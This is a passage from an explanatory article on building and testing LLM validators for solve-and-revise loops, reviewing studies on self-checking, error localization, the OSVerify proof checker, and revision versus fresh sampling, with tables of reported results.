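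Reasoning training made self-checking less useful in Lu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When the post-trained models checked their own answers, they rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their validator gain fell. When they checked answers from other model families, their validator gain rose, especially for Qwen3.

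One explanation is that reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But Kang and colleagues found that such rechecks rarely change the answer. The remaining errors may therefore be ones the model has already checked and accepted, and it will probably accept them again. Spontaneous checking can't fully explain the result, though, because Qwen2.5 hardly does it and still became a worse judge of its own answers after post-training.

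These models are much weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026, so the size of the effects may well have changed. The experiments also used single verdicts, and no solver received a critique or revised its answer. The results are a good reason to include a model from another family among the candidates, but they don't show that it will be the best validator for a particular solver.

### Which tasks are easier to check

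The gains also varied by task: they were larger on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and the logic formulas, and smaller on matrix multiplication. A filled Sudoku grid or a proposed solution to a logic formula is quick to check, but a validator would ordinarily check a matrix product by redoing the multiplication.

Gains were also smaller on common-sense, science and social-science questions, consistent with Song and colleagues' results on trivia. For questions that depend on facts, giving the validator reference documents will probably help more than trying more models.

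Tasks that were easier to solve also tended to bring larger gains when one model checked another, but not when a model checked itself. AIME was an outlier, perhaps because some models had seen similar problems in training.

### Choosing among several answers

A validator can also choose the best of several candidates. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain tested how well newer commercial models do this with their own answers to 86 AIME problems. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them exactly. At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's eight samples was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right answer from the eight on only 41.9%.

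Those percentages correspond to 47 problems and 36, so on 11 problems the model had a correct answer among its samples but chose a wrong one. By Jain's calculation, the model's own choice achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single sample, which implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. Majority voting also fell short of the full possible improvement.

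Jain reports that the stronger of the two solvers had the larger gap between the right answers it produced and the right answers it picked, and concludes that the gap widens with ability. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the stronger solver's gap could be larger because it produced more right answers that it could overlook.

An outside validator helped when it was stronger than the solver and hurt when it was weaker. On 86 problems, selection by a stronger model from another family gave three more right answers than the solver's own choices (a gain of 3.5 points), while selection by a weaker one gave two fewer (a loss of 2.3 points). The pattern is plausible, but differences this small could easily be luck.

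Other evidence suggests that a weaker validator can still provide useful information. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. Some attempts came from Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and stronger model. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, Gemini scored the successful one higher about three-quarters of the time.

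In one task, a model had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's, while the failed attempt never made that comparison on the real database. A validator can spot a missing check in the log without being able to write the query. But Kwok and colleagues did not compare Gemini's choices with what the solver would have chosen, so their result does not contradict Jain's.

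When a validator ranks answers, the way it scores them also matters. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, whole-number scores from judges tied 27% of the time. Their alternative averages all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose one attempt has a 60% chance of scoring 14 and a 40% chance of scoring 15, while another has 55% and 45%. The model would print 14 for both, but the second has the higher average, 14.45 compared with 14.40.

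With 20 score levels, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 73.1% to 77.5%. Scoring three criteria separately and averaging the scores reached 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for the individual criteria. These gains are modest, but they require no training or better model.

### Errors in the model's own reply

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't recheck what is written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message. In Tsui's example, the user asks for 1 + 1. The model doesn't correct the error when its own reply begins by stating that the answer is 3, but it does when the user's message includes that answer with the question.

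Tsui ran this test on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with planted errors, and 448 harder mathematics solutions in which another model had made a real error. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. Its average blind spot over the three sets was 41.4%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

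Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Words such as "wait" and "however" appeared a median of zero times per example in several standard training sets, compared with 30 to 170 times in two sets of reasoning examples. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

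However, every answer in this test was wrong, so the test could not measure corruption. A model that rejected everything would score well. "Wait" may also make a model abandon correct answers, so a builder would have to test it on correct answers before using it.

Tsui found that reasoning models can reject errors planted in their replies, while Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models are poor at checking themselves. These findings are compatible because Tsui's models had not made the planted errors. A reasoning model can easily reject 1 + 1 = 3 in its own reply and still approve a mistake that it made after a page of working.

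Tsui also tested models on mistakes they had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual questions. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right final answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They may have noticed more errors than this, since a model can notice an error without being able to fix it. Even so, changing the apparent author helped the models correct only a small share of these errors.

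Most loops already get that small benefit, because they send the solver's answer to the validator in a new message. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* recommends also starting the validator in a fresh conversation without the reasoning that led to the answer, even if it is the same model. This is easy to try, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and for a proof or a long calculation the validator needs to see the written solution.

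Tsui tested two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. The test is hard to repeat on their successors because it requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which most commercial models don't allow.

### Work without a clear right answer

Research plans and reports have no answer key, so the best available labels are expert opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

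Getting usable labels took a lot of filtering. Before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Keeping only preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77% and left 92 comparisons.

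The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the label in 60% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near the 50% that guessing would give, though both did very well on general tests of agents. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's score is only weak evidence of skill.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Those 18 compared two proposals for the same question, which is usually the kind of comparison a loop requires. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in these cases models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question. Eighteen comparisons is a very small sample, but the result is a reason to test a validator on competing answers to the same request.

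Models can do well at research and still be poor judges of proposals. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, with an efficiency equivalent to needing 2.3 times less computation for the experiments. But those models could change course after seeing results, which a model judging a proposal can't do. So a builder can't assume that the model that does the best work will also be the best judge of it.

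Self-preference, a model's bias toward its own output, is another risk. Lu and colleagues saw it on questions with a right answer, and it may also affect reports and plans, which still need a critical check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A model that approves its own report too readily could leave a person with a lot to fix.

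### Testing a candidate validator

The test should use answers from the actual solver, produced with the prompt and settings that the loop will use. Planted errors are easier to collect, but they can make the validator look more accurate than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 97% of Tsui's planted GSM8K errors when they appeared in the user's message, a far higher rate than models achieved on their own uncorrected mistakes.

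Someone then has to mark the answers without seeing the validator's verdicts. If there is no answer key, at least two experts should mark them independently, because how often they agree shows how well any validator could be expected to do. If the experts agree 77% of the time, a validator that agrees with them 75% of the time is about as good as another expert.

Next, the builder runs the validator with its final prompt and counts how many right and wrong answers it passes and rejects. Suppose it passes 162 of 180 right answers and 36 of 120 wrong ones. These rates match the 90% and 30% in the first example, but with only 120 wrong answers, the false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. If the solver is right 60% of the time, between 78% and 86% of accepted answers would be right. The builder also needs a separate count of verdicts that the code can't read, since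 the loop will have to treat them as either passes or rejections.

A solver with 95% accuracy has to produce about 2,400 answers to give 120 wrong ones. If marking is automatic, the builder can run the validator on all the wrong answers and only a sample of the right ones. The two rates are still valid, but sampling changes the share of accepted answers that are right, so the builder has to calculate that share from the formula, using the solver's real accuracy. Several answers to the same question often contain the same mistake, so 120 wrong answers to 15 questions are much weaker evidence than 120 wrong answers that each come from a different question.

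All the candidates should judge the same answers, and one candidate should be the solver itself, in a fresh conversation. Suppose a second validator passes 24 of the 120 wrong answers, with 18 wrong answers passing only the first validator and 6 passing only the second. If the two were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the second is probably stricter. Both validators pass another 18 wrong answers, so a panel that required approval from both would still accept those. The builder also has to compare how many right answers each candidate rejects, because a validator can reduce false acceptances simply by rejecting more answers of every kind.

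If the validator compares two answers, it should be given each pair in both orders. A choice that changes with the order depends on position rather than quality. For open-ended work, some pairs should contain the solver's answer and a better one written by a person, to measure self-preference directly.

A builder should split the results by type of question, as with the correction and corruption rates. An average false acceptance rate of 30% could combine 5% on arithmetic with 55% on questions of fact, and the builder might then use the validator only for arithmetic. The builder should also repeat the test whenever the solver changes, because the new solver's mistakes may be harder to catch.

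## Getting the validator to find the actual error

A validator can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. In the bakery problem, the solver wrote that 14 × 12 = 158 and that 158 − 95 = 63. If the validator's critique places the error in the subtraction, the solver rechecks a line that was already right and keeps the incorrect 158, so the answer is still wrong after the round.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

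Correcting an answer requires noticing that something is wrong, locating the first mistake, and repairing it. The first mistake matters most because later lines often build on it. In the bakery example, the subtraction is done correctly but uses a wrong number.

Let d be the share of wrong answers that the validator rejects, and l the share of those rejections whose critique names the real error. Let r be the share of answers that the solver repairs when the critique names the real error, and s the share it repairs when the critique misses it. Then:

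correction rate = d × (l × r + (1 − l) × s)

Suppose the validator rejects 300 of 400 wrong answers and identifies the real error in 120 of those 300. The solver repairs 70% of those 120 and 20% of the other 180, which makes 84 + 36 = 120 repairs, a correction rate of 30%. The rate would rise to 40% if the validator rejected every wrong answer but still identified the real error in only 40% of them. It would rise to 39% if the solver repaired every answer whose error was identified, and to 52.5% if the validator identified the real error in every answer it rejected. In this example, the validator's ability to locate errors is the one most worth improving.

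A builder can find the weakest ability by having someone mark the first wrong step in a sample of wrong answers. The solver then revises each answer twice, once given the marked step and once given the validator's critique. The difference between the two repair rates measures how much the validator's failure to locate errors reduces repairs.

### Early tests of each ability

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) studies finding a mistake separately from fixing it. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and closing nested brackets. For four of the five, at least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles.

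Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. The mistakes they had to find were not subtle. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" from the list it was sorting.

Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake when given its true location. Their code deleted the wrong step and everything after it, had the model write a different step in its place, and let it continue from there. As a control, the code did the same from a randomly chosen step.

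| Puzzle | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
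| Nested brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing where the mistake was roughly doubled the number of corrections on most puzzles and more than tripled it on brackets, but the solver still failed to fix most of its wrong answers. It also changed some right answers to wrong ones, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. At these rates, the break-even accuracy for the shuffled objects is about 87%, so a solver above that level would lose accuracy even if it were told exactly where its mistakes were. The rates for right answers are rough because most puzzles had only 45 right answers.

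These models are now old, but locating errors was still a problem two years later. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when given a reference solution.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured all three abilities on the same errors. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Each model then judged its own wrong answers, tried to correct them without help, and tried again with a hint it had generated about which step was wrong.

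| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Hints made GPT-3.5 and Claude worse at repair. DeepSeek improved from 5 repairs to 8, which is too small a change to mean much but doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that hints hurt all three models. The hints probably did harm because many of them pointed to the wrong step. Tyen and colleagues found that hints helped when they were always right.

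Claude flagged 15 of its 148 errors but corrected 43. It could correct errors it hadn't flagged because the correction prompt made it work through the problem again. A loop that revises only rejected answers would have sent at most 15 of the 148 answers to revision. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its errors, but this test, like Tsui's, contained no correct answers, so it could not measure how often the model rejects them.

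### Dividing an answer into steps

A solver usually writes its reasoning as continuous text, which makes it hard for a validator to locate where an error begins. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tested an alternative called Thought-ICS. The code prompts the solver for one observation, calculation or deduction at a time, and each prompt includes the steps so far. If the final answer fails the check, the same model receives the numbered steps and identifies the first wrong one. The code then removes that step and everything after it, and the solver continues from what remains.

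In the comparison method, the model received ordinary continuous reasoning and had to quote the passage containing the error. The text was then cut there. The tests used eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six question sets in mathematics, science and common sense. They used 100 questions from each set except one, which had 40.

The first experiment used the known correct answers to select which solutions to revise, so the models never revised a right answer. Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points over ordinary reasoning. Part of that gain came from writing one step at a time, which improved some first answers before any correction.

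Dividing the solution into separate steps made models much better at locating errors. A cut is clean if no error remains in the text before it. With separate steps, 60% to 80% of cuts were clean, compared with 30% to 45% for continuous text. In continuous text, models tended to pick a passage after the first mistake. Solvers were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer from a clean cut as from one that left an error in place.

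These figures call for caution because three other models, not people, supplied the reference locations, and all three chose the same step only 51% of the time. When they disagreed, the earliest step chosen counted as the error. The larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, so these models were not simply choosing step 1 every time, which would make every cut clean but amount to starting again. Clean cuts may also be more common on easier problems, which would exaggerate their effect on repair.

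The results were much worse when the models had to decide which answers were wrong. With a single verdict per round, the loop turned 10.9% of initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of initially wrong ones. At those rates, the loop would lower the accuracy of any solver that was right more than about 36% of the time. Over successive rounds, the models rejected more of the wrong answers but recognized fewer of the right ones. Taking nine verdicts per round did not help under any of three voting rules, including one that required all nine to reject an answer.

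Most of the damage came from loops that never reached an approval:

| How the loop ended | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The model approved the answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected the answer but could not locate an error | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop reached its round limit | 77.4% | 5.4% |

The middle row describes a validator that judges an answer wrong but can't locate the error. In those cases, and when the loop ran out of rounds, a revised version of Thought-ICS returned the solver's first answer. This turned the loss into a gain in nearly every round, and the revised version beat Self-Refine for every model except the smallest. The rule was based on these same results, so it may work less well on new tasks.

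### Proposing errors and confirming them

Errors are even harder to find in longer proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two hard Olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed 7 of them, even though a much weaker model had written them. Taking a majority vote over five judgments did not fix this.

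Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a validator called OSVerify around the idea that it is easier to confirm a specific error than to find one. It gives the two jobs to separate model calls, a proposer that searches for errors and an error checker that examines each suggestion. It works as follows:

1. The model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again, unless a part is already too small to divide. With the usual two levels of splitting, this gives up to seven pieces of text, counting the whole proof and the two halves.
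2. For each piece, the proposer sees the problem, the complete proof and the piece to concentrate on. It lists possible errors, quoting the text, explaining what is wrong and saying how the mistake affects the result. The list can be empty.
3. The code merges identical suggestions.
4. The error checker sees the problem, the complete proof and one suggested error. It classes the error as not real, minor or substantial, and does this 16 times for each suggestion.
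5. The proof's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

The score is the highest number of votes that any one suggested error receives. Eight suggestions with two votes each give a score of 2, while one suggestion with 15 votes gives 15.

A solution in one of the paper's test sets illustrates a substantial error. The problem concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution wrongly claims that every cut must run all the way across. A square can be cut into one rectangle filling the top half and two smaller squares below, so the vertical cut stops halfway up. No three of these pieces share a corner, so the counterexample meets the problem's conditions. The rest of the proof depends on the false claim, so a local repair can't fix it. The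 expert annotators originally marked the solution as valid, but Nie and colleagues relabeled it after re-examining the set.

If the claim had appeared only in a closing remark, the same error would be real but minor. If the counterexample had broken the rule about corners, the suggested error would not be real.

### Catching invalid proofs without losing valid ones

OSVerify's objective is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the false rejection rate below a fixed cap, such as 5%. Nie and colleagues call the share of invalid proofs rejected the "true negative rate", which equals one minus the false acceptance rate. They cap false rejections because valid proofs of hard problems are rare and wrongly discarding one could lose a discovery, while each invalid proof that passes takes up some of an expert's time.

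The experiments used three sets of proofs. Putnam100 has 58 invalid and 50 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Hard2Verify has 163 invalid and 37 valid competition solutions, all written by models. FirstProof-Eval has 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to research problems. Nie and colleagues chose fairly weak models to imitate a stronger model working on problems it can't reliably solve. The table gives the share of invalid proofs rejected when false rejections are capped at 5%.

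| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, one judgment | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, 16 votes | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means that the single judge rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, so the only way to stay within that limit was to pass every proof. Each of the 16 votes is an independent judgment of the whole proof, and the proof fails if the number of rejections reaches a set threshold.

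The difference matters most when valid proofs are scarce. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proofs are valid, and the Putnam100 rates for gpt-oss-120b apply. Both methods accept about 47 of the valid proofs, but 16 votes also accept 585 invalid ones, compared with 281 for OSVerify. An expert checking the accepted proofs would read about 13 for each valid one after voting, and about 7 after OSVerify.

OSVerify uses more compute than 16 votes, at about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, half of them for the error checker. But extra compute does little for voting. Going from 16 to 64 votes with gpt-oss-120b made almost no difference on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 86.2%. OSVerify's figure is higher here than in the table because Nie and colleagues picked the best combination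 of splitting and votes within that token limit.

They also picked the thresholds on the same proofs that they used for testing, which inflates the results of both methods. In a follow-up test, they set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a target of 5%, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting had no usable threshold at that target, so it rejected nothing. At 10%, OSVerify rejected 47 invalid proofs and 3 valid ones, while voting rejected 17 invalid proofs and 1 valid one.

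The sets are small, so a 5% cap on false rejections allows one on FirstProof-Eval and two on Putnam100. Putnam100's valid proofs are official solutions and its invalid ones come from models, so a validator could partly tell them apart by style. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this danger in proof marking on a different set, where a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a line of three dashes reached 65% accuracy, better than GPT-4.1. OSVerify's advantage on Hard2Verify is better evidence because models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions there.

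### Errors in research papers

OSVerify has also found errors in current mathematics, this time running on frontier models. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints about central research problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's models had missed.

The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision. Rejecting the papers would therefore have been wrong if the aim was to find true theorems, though right if the aim was a correct text. Before setting a threshold, a builder has to decide whether the validator should judge the text or the theorems.

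The second case is a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Shurui Liu (2026) reports that 12 rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so a stronger model can't explain the difference.

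A third case is closer to an ordinary loop. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro revised the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex checked it three more times without finding a problem, but OSVerify caught a second error that invalidated it. A repaired answer therefore needs a fresh check of the whole text, not just the part that changed.

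These catches are impressive, but they are selected successes, so they show that OSVerify can find errors that other reviews miss, but not how often it does. Liu helped write both OSVerify and the Manin paper. Neither account reports how many of OSVerify's suggestions in these papers were false alarms, or what the other models would have found with the same number of tokens and instructions.

### Critiques that invent faults

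A validator that searches hard for errors will also find some that aren't there. Suppose it checks ten correct steps separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to each. The chance of at least one false objection is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. As Tyen and colleagues moved from prompts that asked for one short verdict on the whole solution to prompts that asked for a reasoned check of every step, models recognized far fewer of the flawless solutions as correct. When Mahdavi and colleagues had a model judge proofs step by step and accept only those with no faulty step, the accepted proofs were more often right, but the model rejected so many valid ones that overall accuracy fell.

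Asking for many judgments has the same effect if a single objection is enough to reject a proof. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a rule that rejected a proof if any of 16 judgments was negative exceeded even a 10% cap on false rejections, for both models, on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval.

In long documents, false alarms can far outnumber the real errors found. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had listed. But models rarely reported the same errors when they were run again, which suggests that many of the reports were guesses.

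A stricter prompt does not necessarily make the validator better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues compared prompts on solutions to 19 hard problems, half with the right final answer and half with a wrong one. With a general-purpose prompt, a Qwen3 model accepted 75% of the solutions with right answers, and 58% of everything it accepted was right. With a stricter prompt, taken from a 2025 Olympiad pipeline that sends its solver a bug report, the model accepted only 16% of the solutions with right answers, and 65% of everything it accepted was right. Most of the additional rejections were of solutions with right answers. Some of those solutions may have had flawed reasoning, but the improvement among accepted answers is still too small to justify rejecting so many.

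OSVerify's prompts include several precautions against invented faults. The proposer has to quote the text it objects to and trace the consequences for the result. It is told to ignore typos, routine algebra and well-known theorems cited without proof, and to return an empty list if the proof is correct. The error checker is told that "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL". Before confirming a counterexample, it has to restate the exact claim and check that the counterexample meets every condition. The experiments test the design as a whole, so they don't show how much each instruction contributes.

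Both roles are also given the complete proof, because a step can look unjustified when read without the earlier part of the proof that justifies it. The error checker also needs a standard for judging gaps, because without one the validator can reject almost any proof for lack of detail. For Hard2Verify, omitting a necessary argument is a substantial gap unless the argument is routine. For FirstProof-Eval, where expert sketches are acceptable, the same gap is minor if the proof gives a coherent approach and nothing shows that the approach fails.

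In a revision loop, the solver should receive only the errors that the checker confirms, since an invented fault may lead it to change something that was right. But confirmation does not remove every invented fault. With gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, at least one valid proof always received all 16 votes for a "substantial" error, so OSVerify would have had to pass every proof in the set to avoid false rejections entirely.

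## Revising an answer compared with starting afresh

When a validator rejects an answer, the solver can use the critique to revise it or start afresh. Revising gives the solver another attempt at the question, so a loop can raise accuracy even if its critiques are useless. To find out whether the critiques help, a builder has to compare revising with starting afresh.

### Separating the critique from the extra attempt

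Revision should be compared with as many fresh answers as the same number of tokens would produce. Suppose a solver repairs 25% of its rejected wrong answers when it receives a critique, while a fresh answer to any of the same questions is right 15% of the time. Suppose also that writing the critique and the revision takes as many tokens as writing two fresh answers. At least one of two fresh answers is right 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28% of the time, so starting afresh does slightly better, but only if the loop can pick out the right answer.

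In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran an equal-compute comparison of this kind on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 harder competition problems. Each model wrote 16 independent answers to every question. Mirzaei drew smaller groups from those 16 and took a vote in each to find how accurate voting was with any number of answers from one to 16. Mirzaei then counted all the tokens that a loop generated, including its critiques, and looked up the accuracy of voting with the same number of tokens.

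The 3-billion-parameter model used about 300 tokens for one answer to a GSM8K question. Self-Refine with three rounds used 1,436, enough for nearly five answers. Voting with the same number of tokens scored 88.1%, compared with 83.3% for Self-Refine. A single answer at temperature zero also scored 83.3%, so three rounds of criticism and rewriting had no net effect. Self-Refine matched the single answer in five of the six combinations of model and question set, and scored 2.6 points lower in the sixth.

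In 36 comparisons covering seven prompting methods, no method was reliably better than voting with the same compute, and voting was reliably better in ten. The three methods that always had the model judge or rewrite its own answers scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. This gap persisted as model size increased. On the competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 73.0% with voting.

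Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, in which a model judges its own answer and, if it decides the answer is wrong, writes a reflection and tries again. The smallest model approved every answer it gave, so it never retried, which someone measuring only accuracy would not have noticed. When Mirzaei forced retries, Reflexion was less accurate than voting with the same amount of compute in every setting.

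These are small models, and 150 questions are too few to reliably detect differences of less than about five points. But the token counts favor the loops, because they exclude input, which in a loop includes earlier answers and critiques.

### GPT-4 on four puzzles

Mirzaei's loops had no outside information. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) compared GPT-4 checking its own answers with an external check that makes no mistakes. They used 100 examples of each of four puzzles:

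- Game of 24: combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.
- Graph coloring: color the points of a network, using a fixed number of colors, so that no two joined points match.
- Blocksworld: list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same puzzle with misleading names, so that a move might be called "succumb".

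A program can check any proposed solution exactly. After the validator rejected an answer, GPT-4 received a prompt with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The loop ended when the validator approved an answer or after 15 rounds. Stechly and colleagues then reduced the validator's feedback, first to the earliest error and then to only a statement that the answer was wrong. Finally, they also removed the history and repeatedly asked GPT-4 the original question until the validator approved an answer or the attempts ran out.

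| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| External check, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| External check, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| External check, bare verdict | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Up to 15 fresh answers, external check | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
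| Up to 25 fresh answers, external check | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-checking did the most damage when GPT-4 rejected correct solutions. Stechly and colleagues measured its verdicts separately and found that it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, a false rejection rate of 96%. At that rate, we would expect it to approve fewer than one of the 16 graphs it colored correctly at first. After each false rejection, the solver was prompted to change a correct answer, and the loop tended to reach its round limit with a worse one. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 correct plans, but its overall accuracy as a validator was still 80% because most of the plans it judged were wrong.

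On the Game of 24, GPT-4 rejected 21% of correct expressions, including some that it had correctly calculated came to 24. It also accepted 10.4% of wrong ones, and a loop can check up to 15 wrong answers. If it checked 15 and the judgments were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.896^15, or about 81%.

The external check never rejects a right answer, so the corruption rate is zero and accuracy can only rise. On three of the puzzles, a bare verdict worked about as well as a list of errors, and 25 fresh answers did better than any form of feedback. The solver also reads much less when it starts afresh than when it revises. In a revision loop of 15 attempts, the last prompt contains 14 earlier answers, and the solver reads 105 copies of old answers in total.

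Blocksworld is the exception, as telling GPT-4 the first error in its plan raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 60% when it was told only whether the plan was right and 72% for 25 fresh answers. With 100 problems, gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. They may arise from the form of the puzzle, because if the sixth move in a plan is illegal, the first five are still legal and the solver can build on them. In graph coloring, changing one point's color to fix an error can create another error elsewhere.

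These results support resampling only when a reliable external check can pick out a right answer. When Stechly and colleagues instead took a vote over 15 answers, accuracy on every puzzle was about the same as for a single answer. The puzzles have many valid solutions, so right answers can split the vote.

### Checking a plan one move at a time

Later work overturned part of this. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) ran a self-refinement loop on similar Blocksworld problems with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with an external check. Accuracy also rose from 22.3% to 37.8% on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4's self-checking had reduced it to zero.

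The validator's prompt contained the puzzle's rules and instructions to take each move in turn, look up its preconditions, test whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and measured the effect on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks.

| Validator's prompt | First plan | After up to ten rounds | Model calls per problem |
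|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, routine and worked examples, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Rules, routine and worked examples | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
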